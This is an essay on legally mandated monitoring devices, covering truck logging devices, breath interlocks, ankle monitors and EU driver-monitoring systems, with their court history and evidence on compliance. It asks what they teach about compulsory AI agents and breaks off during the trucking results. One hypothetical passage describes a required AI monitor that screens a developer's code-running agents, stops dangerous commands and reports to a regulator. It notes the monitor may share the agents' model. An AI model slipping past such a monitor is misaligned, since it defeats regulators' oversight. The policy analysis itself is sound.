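# Legally Mandated Monitoring Devices and Their Lessons for Compulsory AI Agents

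## What a mandated device is, and what a compulsory AI agent would be

Laws in the United States and the European Union require several groups of people to carry, fit or drive with equipment that monitors what they do. US truck drivers log their working hours on a unit that reads data from the engine. People convicted of drunk driving breathe into a tester before their car will start. Courts and parole agencies put location-tracking ankle monitors on people awaiting trial or finishing a sentence, and new cars in the EU warn drivers about speed and inattention. A legislature could similarly require the use of an AI system to monitor or assist a person, a firm or another AI system. The record of the older devices, in some cases more than two decades long, shows how such requirements work out.

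A US court can order a driver convicted of drunk driving to use an ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to her car's starter. *Ignition Interlocks* (Mayer, 2019), a toolkit for the US road-safety agency, explains to state officials how it works. The driver blows into a handset before starting the car. In most states the engine will not start if her reading is above 0.02 grams of alcohol per decilitre, which can happen after heavy drinking the night before. That limit is a quarter of the level at which Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group, counts a driver as drunk in its *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026). Ten or fifteen minutes after the car starts, she must give another sample, and she has several minutes to find a safe place to stop and do so. An interlock never shuts off a car that is already on the road, but if she ignores the request, an alarm such as the horn or the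 lights goes on until she gives a clean sample or turns off the ignition. The device logs the date and time of each breath test, each start and stop, the miles driven and any attempt to tamper. The company that services it passes the log to the authority that supervises her. She pays about $3 to $4 a day for all this.

### Definition and functions

A *mandated device* is equipment that a law, regulation or court order requires someone to carry, install or build in, and that observes or constrains conduct. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), on the safety equipment of new vehicles, requires both a tyre-pressure monitor and a system that warns a distracted driver. The warning system is a mandated device, but the tyre-pressure monitor is not, because it observes a tyre, not conduct. The regulation also requires a standard connection through which a garage can later fit an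 interlock. The connection is not a mandated device by itself, because it observes nobody until someone uses it.

The definition includes conditional requirements. Most interlock laws require an offender to use the device only if she chooses to drive. According to MADD, 37 states do not make every offender use one before getting a full licence back, so some people wait out the period without driving. The definition also includes requirements that precede any finding of guilt. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, counted thirteen states that require interlocks during suspensions before conviction. IIHS (2026) treats an interlock as "required" where it is the only way to drive legally.

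Mandated devices perform five functions. A device *records* when it stores data about conduct, and it *locates* when that data shows where a person or vehicle is. It *warns* when it signals to the person it observes, who remains free to carry on. It *blocks* when it prevents an act or stops it partway. It *reports* when data or an alert reaches someone else, such as a court, an employer or an inspector.

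One device can do several of these. The driver's interlock does four: it would have blocked the start if she had failed the test, it warns her about a missed retest, it records everything, and it reports through the service company. It lacks the fifth, location tracking, since location is not in Mayer's list of the data that all interlocks capture. The event data recorder in new EU cars, by contrast, only records. It stores speed, braking and similar data from just before, during and just after a crash, and the driver cannot switch it off. But the regulation forbids it to store anything that would identify the car or its owner, and national authorities may have the data only for accident research and analysis.

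### Four families of device

An *electronic logging device* (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and automatically records driving time. Most US long-haul drivers have had to use one since December 2017. It helps enforce the *hours-of-service rules*, which limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day, followed by 10 hours off. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reported that these rules covered 3.42 million commercial drivers.

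The *ignition interlock* is the breath tester in the scene above. Courts impose it in some states and licensing agencies in others, typically for six months or more. Thirty-four states and Washington, D.C., now require it after a first offence. Cost estimates vary by source. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) cites a federal estimate of $70 to $125 a month, plus installation and removal.

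An *ankle monitor* reports to a supervising authority, using radio to detect whether the wearer is at home or satellite positioning to track their location. A variant samples sweat for alcohol and reports every hour. *Electronic Monitoring*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the practice, describes wearers who must charge the device daily, need permission to leave home, and set off an alarm if they enter a forbidden part of the city. Some are on parole or probation, some are awaiting trial, and others are immigrants with pending cases.

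The EU systems come with the car. *Intelligent speed assistance* (ISA) reads the speed limit from signs, maps or roadside signals, and warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds the limit. Other systems check for drowsiness or distraction. Distraction systems use a camera behind the steering wheel to watch the driver, according to Service Public, the French government's information site. The EU phased these systems in, and distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

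| | Electronic logging device | Ignition interlock | Ankle monitor | EU speed and attention systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Trucking firm and driver | Drunk-driving offender, in some states before conviction | Person on parole, on probation or awaiting trial; some immigrants | Vehicle manufacturer |
| What is measured | Engine activity, miles, time, place | Alcohol in breath | Presence at home, or position; sometimes alcohol in sweat | Speed against the limit; signs of drowsiness or distraction |
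| What the device does | Records, locates, reports | Blocks the start, warns, records, reports | Locates, records, reports | Warns |
| Who sees the data | Driver, firm, safety inspectors | Service company, court or licensing agency | Supervising authority and its contractor | Nobody outside the car |
| Who pays | Trucking firm | Offender, about $3–4 a day | Often the wearer, $3–35 a day plus set-up | Car buyer, through the price |

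In the EU, manufacturers must build in speed assistance, but the driver may switch it off for a journey, and it comes back on at the next start. Even when it is on, the driver must be able to exceed the limit. A technical text from the Council of the European Union bars the system from keeping or transmitting data on particular speeding incidents, except what it needs to function or what other vehicle rules require. A parallel Council text bars the distraction system from identifying the driver.

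The table's first row does not show who bears the legal duty and who is observed. The interlock and the ankle monitor observe the person under the duty. The ELD observes the driver, but the federal rule, in eCFR's *Driver's record of duty status* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), requires the firm to install the device and make each driver use it. The firm buys the device, and under eCFR's *Motor carrier responsibilities* it must choose one from the regulator's list, manage the accounts, keep a back-up of the records for six months and produce them for officials. Drivers have duties too, such as entering changes of duty status and certifying each day's log. eCFR also gives them a right to see their own records without going through the firm, if the device still holds them.

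### What falls outside the term

Employers also monitor workers for their own reasons, sometimes with the same equipment the law requires. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking, explains in its *FAQ* that the ELD rule does not require real-time tracking of trucks or data on speed, braking or steering. The rule also does not require the device to flag violations of the hours-of-service rules, though some makers offer that feature. A firm may track its trucks live for business purposes, provided it does not use the information to harass drivers into breaking the rules. Because one device can record driving time as the law requires and also perform functions the employer chooses, it is better to ask whether the law requires each function than whether it requires the device.

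Insurers and rating bodies encourage monitoring through price and reputation. An insurer may offer a lower premium to a motorist who accepts a recorder in the car, but the motorist can decline and pay more. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-safety ratings for new cars, gives points for systems that monitor the driver in real time. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* makes continuous eye and head tracking a condition of the highest ratings from 2026. A manufacturer that omits this tracking gets a worse rating but can still sell the car, whereas a model without the distraction warning required by EU law cannot be approved.

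Speed cameras are compulsory in another way. The state owns the camera and places it at the roadside, where it observes whoever passes, and motorists don't have to carry, install or pay for anything. ISA also compares the car's speed with the limit, but it travels with the driver and reports the result only to the driver.

### Three cases of a compulsory AI agent

A *compulsory AI agent* is an AI system that the law requires a person, a firm or an AI developer to run, and that monitors, advises, reports or blocks. AI researchers often reserve "agent" for systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions of their own, but the definition here also includes systems that only watch and report. Unlike most of the devices above, a compulsory AI agent draws conclusions from material such as messages, images or a run of payments, usually by a rule that nobody wrote down in advance. An interlock,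 for example, only compares one number with another. The distraction camera is a borderline case, since it has to infer inattention from pictures of a driver.

An AI agent is compulsory only if the law requires someone to run it. A law that sets conditions for firms that choose to use AI in hiring does not compel anyone to use it. A harder case is a law that requires a result, such as detecting fraud, that firms can in practice achieve only with AI. Trucking shows where to draw the line. Drivers had to record their hours long before 2017, but they could do it by hand. On 18 December 2017 the law began, with some exceptions, to require a recording device. By the same test, the fraud law would make an AI agent compulsory only if it required firms to use AI.

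Three cases follow from who has to run the system and whom it observes; the examples are hypothetical.

*A person has to run an AI system that watches or advises that same person.* A court might order someone on probation to keep an assistant on his phone that reads his messages and location, advises him to leave a bar and alerts his probation officer if he stays. This case is closest to the interlock and the ankle monitor. Advice goes beyond the five functions because it tells him what he should do next, whereas a warning tells him that he has crossed a line. A duty to run the assistant is separate from a duty to obey it, so the law would have to settle whether ignoring the advice is a violation. Under the EU rules for speed assistance, the driver may ignore the prompt, though the speed limit still applies.

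*A firm has to use an AI system on its staff or customers.* A trucking firm might have to use one that reads messages between dispatchers and drivers for signs of pressure to exceed the hours limits, or a bank might have to use one that blocks suspicious transfers. The ELD is the closest parallel, because the firm has the legal duty and chooses the product, which then monitors other people. The system would affect staff and customers differently, since an employee's pay and job may depend on what it reports, while a customer may never learn that it exists.

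*An AI developer has to monitor its own AI systems with another AI system.* A law might require a company whose AI agents write and execute code to check their commands with a separate monitor that logs them, stops the dangerous ones and reports serious cases to a regulator. None of the four families matches this well. The tyre-pressure monitor is closer in form, since it is also a machine monitoring a machine, but an AI agent that sends messages or spends money does something much nearer to human conduct than anything a tyre does. The developer may also have built the monitor, perhaps from the same underlying model as the agents. If the law instead required the developer to scan its users' conversations for signs of crime, it would be monitoring its customers and would be in the same position as the bank.

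## How a device becomes compulsory

A government needs a legal ground to make people carry or install a monitor, and lawmakers have relied on three for the devices described so far. Truckers must use electronic logs as a condition of working in a regulated trade. Drunk-driving offenders and wearers of ankle monitors have a conviction or a pending charge, and the device is a penalty or a condition of staying out of jail. EU law bars manufacturers from selling new cars without the required device, so buyers get one regardless of their conduct.

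### A condition of the trade: truck logs

Congress first ordered limits on truckers' hours in 1935, and from 1938 drivers recorded their hours in pencil on paper logs. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so some drove longer than the rules allowed and wrote down fewer hours. According to sources cited by the Congressional Research Service, some drivers said they had no choice because dispatchers gave them schedules they could not meet legally. Inspectors had almost no way to check the logs, which were called "comic books", according to IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016).

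A bill in Congress to require tachographs (mechanical recorders of driving time) in all trucks and buses failed in 1971. The most persistent advocate of an automatic recorder was the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It petitioned the Department of Transportation to require one in October 1986, and the department refused two months later. IIHS asked again in 1987, in 1989 for trucks carrying hazardous materials, and in 1995 together with five other safety groups. The federal regulator proposed a mandate in 2000 as part of a rewrite of the rules on drivers' hours, but the version it issued in 2003 allowed more driving time and left the recorder out. The EU moved faster, requiring mechanical tachographs in large trucks from the 1980s and switching to electronic ones in 2006.

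The American Trucking Associations, a trade group for trucking companies, opposed a US mandate for automatic logs for years, softened its position in 2005, and by 2010 had made a mandate a top legislative priority. Voluntary use helps explain the change. Many carriers had by then installed the logs to collect data on their fleets, so they had little to lose from a law that made their rivals buy them. Industry representatives also argued that a universal rule would remove the advantage of firms that broke the limits on driving hours. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, whose members drive their own trucks, never dropped its opposition.

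In 2010 the regulator issued a rule requiring recorders only for carriers with a bad record of hours violations. The owner-operators challenged it, arguing that recorders could be used to harass drivers. A dispatcher who can see that a driver has two legal hours left can press him to use them, even if he is exhausted. In August 2011 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, struck down the rule, finding that the regulator had not prevented such harassment, as federal law already required.

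In 2012 Congress then ordered the regulator to require the devices, so the remaining argument was about how to do it. The regulator made a new proposal in 2014 that expressly prohibited harassment, and issued the final rule in December 2015. The owner-operators sued within days, and the case returned to the Seventh Circuit, which upheld the rule on 31 October 2016.

The owner-operators argued, among other things, that the log was an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The judges did not need to decide whether it was a search, because they held that inspecting the data would be reasonable in any case. US courts call trucking a *pervasively regulated industry*, meaning that the government has supervised it so closely and for so long that people who enter it can expect less privacy. Officials may inspect such a business without a warrant, regardless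 of what the individual driver has done, if the government has a substantial interest, if the scheme could not work without surprise inspections, and if the rules limit the inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

The regulator justified the rule by estimating that each year the logs would save 26 lives, prevent 562 injuries and cut the industry's costs by more than $1 billion, mainly in paperwork. The safety estimate was poorly supported. Fatigue is often said to cause up to 20 per cent of truck and bus crashes, but a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that nobody had enough information for a reliable estimate. Tiredness, unlike alcohol, leaves no trace that an investigator can measure afterwards. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service still could not tell how the mandate had affected safety.

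There was a stronger case that the logs would make drivers obey the hours limits, and some of the complaints supported it. Livestock haulers protested that the devices made their long trips impossible, since every stop is dangerous for the animals. But the new rule had not changed the limits, so the protest suggested that some haulers had routinely been exceeding them. Congress repeatedly gave the haulers temporary waivers.

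### A penalty or a condition of release: interlocks and ankle monitors

People must use an interlock or an ankle monitor only after a specific event, usually a conviction and sometimes only a charge. Legislatures began with the people for whom a requirement was easiest to justify. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) classifies the laws of 49 states and Washington, D.C., excluding California because its rules varied by county. In mid-2001, 34 of these 50 jurisdictions did not require interlocks for any class of drunk driver. Ten required them for repeat offenders, three for repeat offenders and people caught with very high alcohol levels, and three for everyone convicted. By mid-2019, 29 required them for every offender and only six had no requirement.

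| Jurisdictions requiring interlocks of | 2001 | 2007 | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular class of offender | 34 | 22 | 7 | 6 |
| Repeat offenders | 10 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Repeat and high-alcohol offenders | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| All offenders | 3 | 5 | 19 | 29 |

MADD pushed for the all-offender laws from 2006 on. The same 2012 statute that ordered truck logs also offered federal grants to states that passed all-offender laws. The American Beverage Institute, a restaurant lobby, objected that such laws treated a first offender just over the limit like a habitual drunk driver. Supporters relied mainly on studies of reoffending, which Teoh and colleagues summarise as showing a 64 per cent fall while the device is on the car. That figure describes offenders who had an interlock fitted, and many offenders covered by the laws never get one. Before legislatures made interlocks compulsory,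 drivers had rarely used them voluntarily, but judges and licensing agencies had used them at their discretion.

Ankle monitoring began with volunteers. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ralph Schwitzgebel and colleagues at Harvard tested radio transmitters on offenders who agreed to wear them, hoping to encourage good behaviour. The first judge to order a monitor was Jack Love of Albuquerque, New Mexico, who in 1983 had a bracelet fitted to a man who had broken the terms of his probation. Monitoring then spread without a national statute, through state laws, court orders and agency policies, encouraged by officials looking for cheaper options than jail and by the companies that sell the service. Law professor Kate Weisburd's *Punitive Surveillance* (2022), based on almost 250 state and local agency records, reports that all fifty states now use monitoring in some form and attributes its recent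 growth to budget cuts, bail reform, the Covid-19 epidemic in prisons and bipartisan interest in alternatives to incarceration.

Resistance came later than in trucking and was less organised, since people on probation have no trade association. Some states also automatically require the device for certain crimes, so no official decides whether a particular person needs it. Most of the lawsuits described below concern these laws.

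### The consent argument

Defenders of monitoring often justify it by saying that the wearer accepted it to stay out of prison. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The wearer agreed to the monitor.
2. Without it, the wearer would have been in jail.
3. Jail takes away more privacy and liberty than a monitor does.
4. A person who accepts a smaller loss to avoid a larger one, which the state could lawfully have imposed, has no complaint about the smaller loss.

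On this reasoning, the monitoring is legitimate whatever it reveals about the wearer. Weisburd collects decisions in which courts reason this way about supervision in general. In 1969 a federal appeals court told a man on probation that he could have chosen prison instead and had to accept the restrictions that came with his choice. In 2005 another federal appeals court upheld a blanket waiver of Fourth Amendment rights, reasoning that prison invades privacy more than home searches on demand do.

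Weisburd argues that defendants usually do not agree to monitoring. Courts often impose it without any option to refuse, and some statutes require it for particular offences. When a defendant does sign, she thinks the signature mostly lets judges avoid a hard constitutional question. She also thinks that if the parties could not bargain over conditions, prosecutors would probably ask for monitoring as part of the sentence, and judges would impose it. A defender of consent-based monitoring could reply that courts enforce plea bargains, which are also made under the threat of prison. This reply has some force for a defendant who had a lawyer and a real offer, but none for someone whom a statute automatically required to wear a monitor.

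Weisburd's empirical objection to the premise about jail seems the most damaging. She finds no evidence that courts consistently use monitors in place of incarceration. Most often, people serve a prison term and then get a monitor on top of probation or parole. For someone the court would have released anyway, the monitor is an added burden, so comparing it with a cell is irrelevant. Weisburd grants that some wearers would otherwise be locked up. Samuel Wiseman, another legal scholar, argued in 2014 for monitoring as a fairer and cheaper substitute for bail, and his case is strongest for people who sit in jail before trial because they cannot pay. The consent argument therefore depends on what the court would have done with each wearer without the device, and nobody collects that information nationally.

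Weisburd accepts that prison is worse, and argues that monitoring restricts movement, privacy and speech in the same ways, to a lesser degree. But she argues that being better than prison does not make monitoring legitimate. She borrows an analogy from the writer Michelle Alexander: a person freed from slavery would prefer life under segregation, but that preference did not justify segregation. The analogy is contentious because a prison sentence can be a lawful punishment for a crime the prisoner committed, and slavery never was.

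Cases in her own footnotes raise a simpler problem. Courts have struck down probation conditions that required church attendance or forbade having children, although a defendant might well have preferred either to a cell. So the power to jail someone does not include the power to impose every milder condition. The state has to justify the monitor by what it does, and the defendant's consent is not enough by itself.

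The legal label a court gives monitoring determines how the state must justify it. If a court treats monitoring as a condition of a sentence, the state need only show that it reasonably relates to an aim such as rehabilitation or public safety, and Weisburd complains that almost anything passes. If a court treats it as civil regulation, the constitutional bans on cruel punishment and retroactive penalties do not apply. Wisconsin's highest court treated satellite tracking as regulation in 2017, while Michigan's had called lifetime monitoring a punishment in 2012. Weisburd agrees with Michigan's court but doubts that calling monitoring a punishment would limit it much by itself.

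### Lifetime monitoring after *Grady v. North Carolina*

The consent argument cannot justify a monitor that the state fits after a person's sentence is over. Torrey Grady was twice convicted of sexual offences in North Carolina. After he had served his time for the second, a court ordered him to wear a satellite tracker for the rest of his life. He argued that this was an unreasonable search, but the state courts said a ruling about police work did not apply because the programme was civil.

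The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the North Carolina courts' decision in March 2015, in a short unsigned opinion. Three years earlier it had held that police conduct a search when they attach a satellite tracker to a suspect's car, because they physically intrude on private property to obtain information. By the same reasoning, the justices wrote, a state conducts a search when it attaches a tracker to someone's body without consent. This applied even though the programme was civil, because the Fourth Amendment also covers searches outside criminal investigations. North Carolina had also argued that there was no evidence its programme collected any information. In reply, the justices pointed to the programme's name, satellite-based monitoring, and to the statute, which required continuous tracking.

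The court did not decide whether the search was reasonable, which depends on all the circumstances, including the search's purpose and how far it intrudes on the privacy a person can reasonably expect. The ruling left lower courts with a balancing test and little guidance on how to apply it, and they have reached different results.

Two state supreme courts ruled against lifetime monitoring in 2019, both in cases about people who had finished their sentences. Criminal Legal News' *Georgia Supreme Court Holds Statute Authorizing Lifetime GPS Monitoring* describes the Georgia decision, which struck down a law that made people classed as sexually dangerous predators wear a tracker until death. North Carolina's court, hearing Grady's case again, found his monitoring unreasonable. According to the UNC School of Government, the court extended its ruling to everyone who was under no form of supervision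 and was being tracked for life solely as a repeat offender.

The Supreme Court of North Carolina was more receptive two years later, when the cases involved other categories of offender. In *State v. Hilton* (2021), the majority held that monitoring a limited category of sex offenders was constitutional so long as it was reasonable. That year the court also upheld lifetime monitoring of a man convicted of kidnapping, robbery and rape, and described the ankle monitor as unobtrusive, according to Justia's summary of *State v. Strudwick*. Meanwhile, the legislature had decided to cap monitoring at ten years. Justice Anita Earls, who wrote the 2019 opinion, called the *Hilton* majority's view a "soon-to-be-irrelevant conclusion", the reporter Gary Robertson wrote.

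The Seventh Circuit, which had ruled twice on truck logs, has been the court most willing to allow lifetime tracking. Justia's *Belleau v. Wall* (2016) concerns a man who left civil confinement in 2010 because a psychologist thought he was no longer more likely than not to offend again. Wisconsin law still required him to wear a tracker for life. The court allowed this, citing a National Institute of Justice study in which satellite monitoring of sex offenders reduced reoffending more than ordinary parole supervision did. The study was indirect evidence in Belleau's case because it covered people on parole, and he was not on parole. JURIST's *Seventh Circuit upholds lifetime GPS monitoring for some convicted sex offenders* (2022) reports that the court also ruled that year against a group of repeat offenders, who could stop wearing the tracker only by moving permanently to another state.

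A Wisconsin class action then raised the question again for about 680 people no longer under criminal supervision (Midpage, *Antrim v. Hoy*, 2025). Their lawyers argued before the Seventh Circuit in 2025 (Courthouse News, *Convicted sex offenders challenge Wisconsin's lifetime GPS tracking at Seventh Circuit*, 2025).

Massachusetts, by contrast, requires the government to justify monitoring for each wearer. Its legislature had ordered satellite monitoring for the whole probation of anyone convicted of certain sex offences. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that judges could not impose it without weighing the government's need against the defendant's loss of privacy. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Richard Arnold* (2025), a man who had pleaded guilty to raping his child objected to wearing a tracker for ten years. A judge had weighed the evidence, including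 the victims' fear of him, and kept the monitor on. In December 2025 the high court sent the case back because the judge had made no findings about the ten-year term.

The court reasoned that each extra year of monitoring adds to what the state learns and to the burden on the wearer's body. The Massachusetts trackers recorded the wearer's position every minute, as well as speed, so an official could tell walking from running, and the state kept the data indefinitely. The state must prove that monitoring is reasonable for the entire period, even when the statute clearly requires it. The Massachusetts Appeals Court, the state's intermediate court, had reached the same view six months earlier in *Commonwealth vs. Raymond Streed* (2025).

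The Michigan Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the question. State law requires lifetime monitoring for some sexual offences, without assessing the individual or allowing the monitor to be removed. Daryl Martin, a convicted man, argued that this was both an unreasonable search and a cruel or unusual punishment. Weisburd and Kilgore (2025), in *Brief Amici Curiae of Professor Kate Weisburd and James Kilgore*, supported him and asked the court at least to require an assessment of each person's risk. Kilgore, a researcher and activist, had himself worn a monitor for a year after prison. The State of Michigan (2025) defended the law on both counts and argued that the rulings from Georgia and North Carolina did not apply in Michigan. The court heard the argument in March 2025 and declined to review the case in December. Its order in *People of the State of Michigan v Daryl William Martin* (2025)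 gives no reason except that the justices were not persuaded they should review it. Ten days later they agreed to hear a new case on the same questions, which was still open in August 2026, according to the Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Michigan Supreme Court sentencing decisions, term 2025-2026* (2026).

Courts mostly agree that requiring someone to wear an ankle monitor is a search, and that protecting people from sexual violence is a strong reason for it. They disagree about whether the state may rely on the danger posed by a category of offenders or must prove that monitoring is justified for the individual. Wisconsin allows the state to rely on the category, while in Massachusetts even a conviction for child rape does not settle how long the monitoring may last.

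### A condition of sale: EU vehicle rules

The EU makes devices in cars compulsory without assessing individual drivers. A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the EU until a national authority certifies that it meets the common technical rules, a procedure known as *type approval*. By adding speed assistance or distraction warning to those rules, EU lawmakers reach everyone who buys a new car, with no court hearing or signed agreement. People who keep an old car are unaffected, so the devices spread only as fast as owners replace their vehicles.

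The European Commission proposed the package in May 2018. Road-safety groups such as the European Transport Safety Council had campaigned for it, above all for speed assistance. The carmakers' association, ACEA, accepted much of the package but objected that speed assistance was not ready, because road signs differ between countries and digital maps go out of date. The lawmakers kept the system and made concessions on how it would work, including the driver's right to exceed the limit and to switch the system off. The European Parliament approved the text in April 2019 by 578 votes to 30, and the regulation became law that November. It took effect in stages:

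| Equipment in cars | New models | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance, drowsiness warning, crash data recorder, connection for an interlock | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction warning | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

The Commission forecast that the whole package would save more than 25,000 lives and prevent at least 140,000 serious injuries by 2038, but these figures combined systems that watch the driver with others, such as automatic braking, that do not. As in trucking, voluntary use had come first. Carmakers already sold cars that read speed signs, and Euro NCAP had been giving points for speed assistance since 2009. But buyers had chosen those cars, so their experience was weaker evidence of how drivers would treat a system they had not asked for. In 2021 the US Congress ordered its own regulator to write a similar requirement for technology that detects impaired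 drivers.

### A device that everyone must carry

None of the three grounds was designed for a whole population. A law requiring every resident over 12 to carry a location tracker would apply without any conviction, licensed trade or purchase. Weisburd quotes two journalists who thought Americans would rise up against such a law, and she points out that people on ankle monitors already live with this kind of tracking.

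Truck logs are justified on the ground that trucking is a pervasively regulated industry, which would not justify a tracker for everyone, because living in a country is not a trade. US courts have also defined such industries narrowly. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected Los Angeles's claim that hotels qualified, and said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Lower courts have added others, including trucking. A legislature could come closest to a universal duty by making the tracker a condition of the ordinary driving licence. That would cover most adults, and someone who refused would lose much more of daily life than a trucker who changes jobs.

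The ground for requiring interlocks and ankle monitors more clearly fails to justify a device for everyone. It depends on something the person did or is charged with doing and, in Massachusetts, also on evidence about him in particular. Courts that accept lifetime monitoring have stressed its limits. Chief Justice Paul Newby, writing for the majority in *Hilton*, defended North Carolina's programme because it did not let officials "indiscriminately search unidentified individuals", as Robertson reported. A tracker for everyone would allow such searches. The consent argument fails too, because an innocent person has no lawful jail term to avoid by accepting a device.

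Product approval can reach the most people. It cannot oblige anyone to carry a device, but a legislature could require a tracking function in every new phone, and people would carry the phones out of habit. Few could realistically do without one, and no court would have to consider owners individually. US rules have done something similar for a limited purpose. They have long required mobile networks to locate people who call the emergency number, which is one reason phones can determine their own position.

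In the US, the legal obstacle would arise when officials wanted the data. *Grady* depended on the state's physical intrusion on a person's body, so it does not obviously protect someone who bought the phone herself. In June 2026 the Supreme Court closed part of that gap in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about geofence warrants, which police use to get location data on every phone that was near a place at a given time. According to *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (Crocker and Lynch, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the justices held that even short-term tracking of this kind is a search. *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants* (Totenberg and Martin, 2026) reports a majority of six to three. A law would avoid most of this problem if it kept the data on the phone, as the EU keeps speeding data in the car, instead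 of sending it to the police.

A government that wanted to require people outright to carry a device would need some other ground, such as an emergency. In May 2020 Qatar required people to run a contact-tracing app on their phones whenever they left home. Those who refused could face up to three years in prison under an infectious disease law. Qatar dropped the requirement for most places in November 2022.

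## Compliance and safety: electronic truck logs

Congress ordered electronic logs because tired truck drivers cause crashes, but an ELD measures how long the truck has been moving and cannot detect fatigue. *Compliance* is the degree to which people obey a rule, here the limits on driving hours. The *outcome* is the harm the rule is meant to reduce, here deaths and injuries on the road. A device can improve compliance without improving the outcome if the rule is only loosely connected to the harm, or if people obey the rule but start doing something else just as dangerous.

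Driving time is a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the harm the law is meant to prevent. It is useful only to the extent that long hours make drivers tired and tiredness makes them crash. In June 2014 a truck in New Jersey hit a limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four others. The Congressional Research Service notes that the truck's driver had driven his own car for 12 hours, from Georgia to Delaware, before his shift began. An electronic log would have shown those 12 hours as time off duty.

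### What the log records and what the driver enters

An ELD usually plugs into the diagnostic port, which mechanics use to read the engine's computer. When a driver logs in and starts the engine, the device records the time, the mileage, the engine hours and the truck's position to within about a mile. While she checks the tyres or waits for a warehouse to load the trailer, it records only that the truck is stationary, so she has to enter her own status: off duty, resting in the sleeper berth, or on duty but not driving. Once the truck moves faster than about 5 mph, the device automatically switches her to "driving" and records its position every hour. If she then stops for five minutes, it prompts her to confirm that she is still driving, and if she doesn't respond within a minute, it switches her to on duty but not driving. She can correct mistakes with a written note, but the device keeps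 the original entry, and the rules do not let her change her own driving time to rest.

At a roadside inspection, the driver sends the officer her log files for that day and the previous seven days. The officer sees each day as a line that moves between the four statuses over 24 hours, and looks for more than 11 hours of driving, driving after the 14th hour, or too many hours in the week. Paper logs used 15-minute blocks, whereas the devices record time to the second, according to *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023) in Land Line, the magazine of the owner-operators' association.

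The officer can rely on the driving time much more than on the other hours in the log. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains why drivers still misreport those other hours. Carriers rarely pay for waiting, but waiting uses up the weekly limit, which for many drivers is 70 hours on duty in eight days. Suppose a driver spends 11 hours driving and three hours waiting at loading docks on each of five days. If she logs the waiting truthfully, she has used all 70 hours and cannot drive on the sixth day. If she logs it as off duty, her record shows 55 hours and she can. The log shows that the truck was parked at a warehouse, but not whether she was resting or working.

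This gap matters because total working time may predict danger better than driving time. The National Academies describe a study that filmed drivers and counted near-crashes and similar errors. The risk differed little between the 8th and the 11th hour of driving, but it rose with total hours worked when drivers combined driving with several hours of other work. However, a comparison of logs and crashes at three carriers supports the driving limit, since it found that the risk tripled in the 11th hour.

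### The 2015 forecast

When FMCSA issued the final rule in 2015, it forecast that the logs would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, including those behind the 26 deaths and 562 injuries mentioned earlier. It reasoned that drivers who could no longer hide their hours would drive less while tired. The agency valued the avoided crashes at about $575 million a year. It estimated paperwork savings of $2.4 billion and total costs of $1.8 billion, so by its own figures the rule would have paid for itself without preventing any crashes.

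The OOIDA Foundation is the research arm of the owner-operators' association. Its January 2016 *Review of FMCSA's Regulatory Evaluation of Electronic Logging Devices* accuses the agency of "manipulation of statistics" in producing these numbers. The association was hardly neutral, but the forecast did have an obvious weakness. The evidence for the safety effect came largely from carriers that had chosen to buy recorders, while the rule would mostly affect carriers that had not.

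### What small carriers did after December 2017

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, studied the mandate's effects using about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. A crash is recordable if someone dies, someone needs immediate treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle has to be towed. The data cover almost a year before the mandate, light enforcement from 18 December 2017, and five months of strict enforcement from 1 April 2018.

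Crashes vary with the weather and the economy, so a before-and-after count would show little about the mandate's effect. The researchers instead compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, according to a University of Arkansas summary of the paper. The mandate changed almost nothing for the large carriers, but they faced the same weather and economy. The method, called *difference in differences*, subtracts the change at the large carriers from the change at the small ones and attributes the remainder to the mandate. It is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the mandate.

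The logs clearly improved compliance. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 6 per cent before the mandate to 3.8 per cent under light enforcement and 2.5 per cent under strict enforcement. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, a trade magazine article by Scott and his co-authors in MHL News, gives figures for the smallest firms, owner-operators with a single truck. The share of their inspections with an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, fell from 10.6 per cent before the mandate to 6.0 per cent under strict enforcement, and then levelled off at 5 to 6 per cent. The researchers suspected that some drivers still took the chance because inspections are rare.

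The figures for crashes and dangerous driving moved in the opposite direction. The table compares roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same months of 2017.

| Change, 2017 to 2018 | One truck | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable crashes per week | +11.6% | Roughly the same rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |
| Unsafe-driving citations per week | +43.4% (from 248 to 356) | +18.6% | +6.5% |

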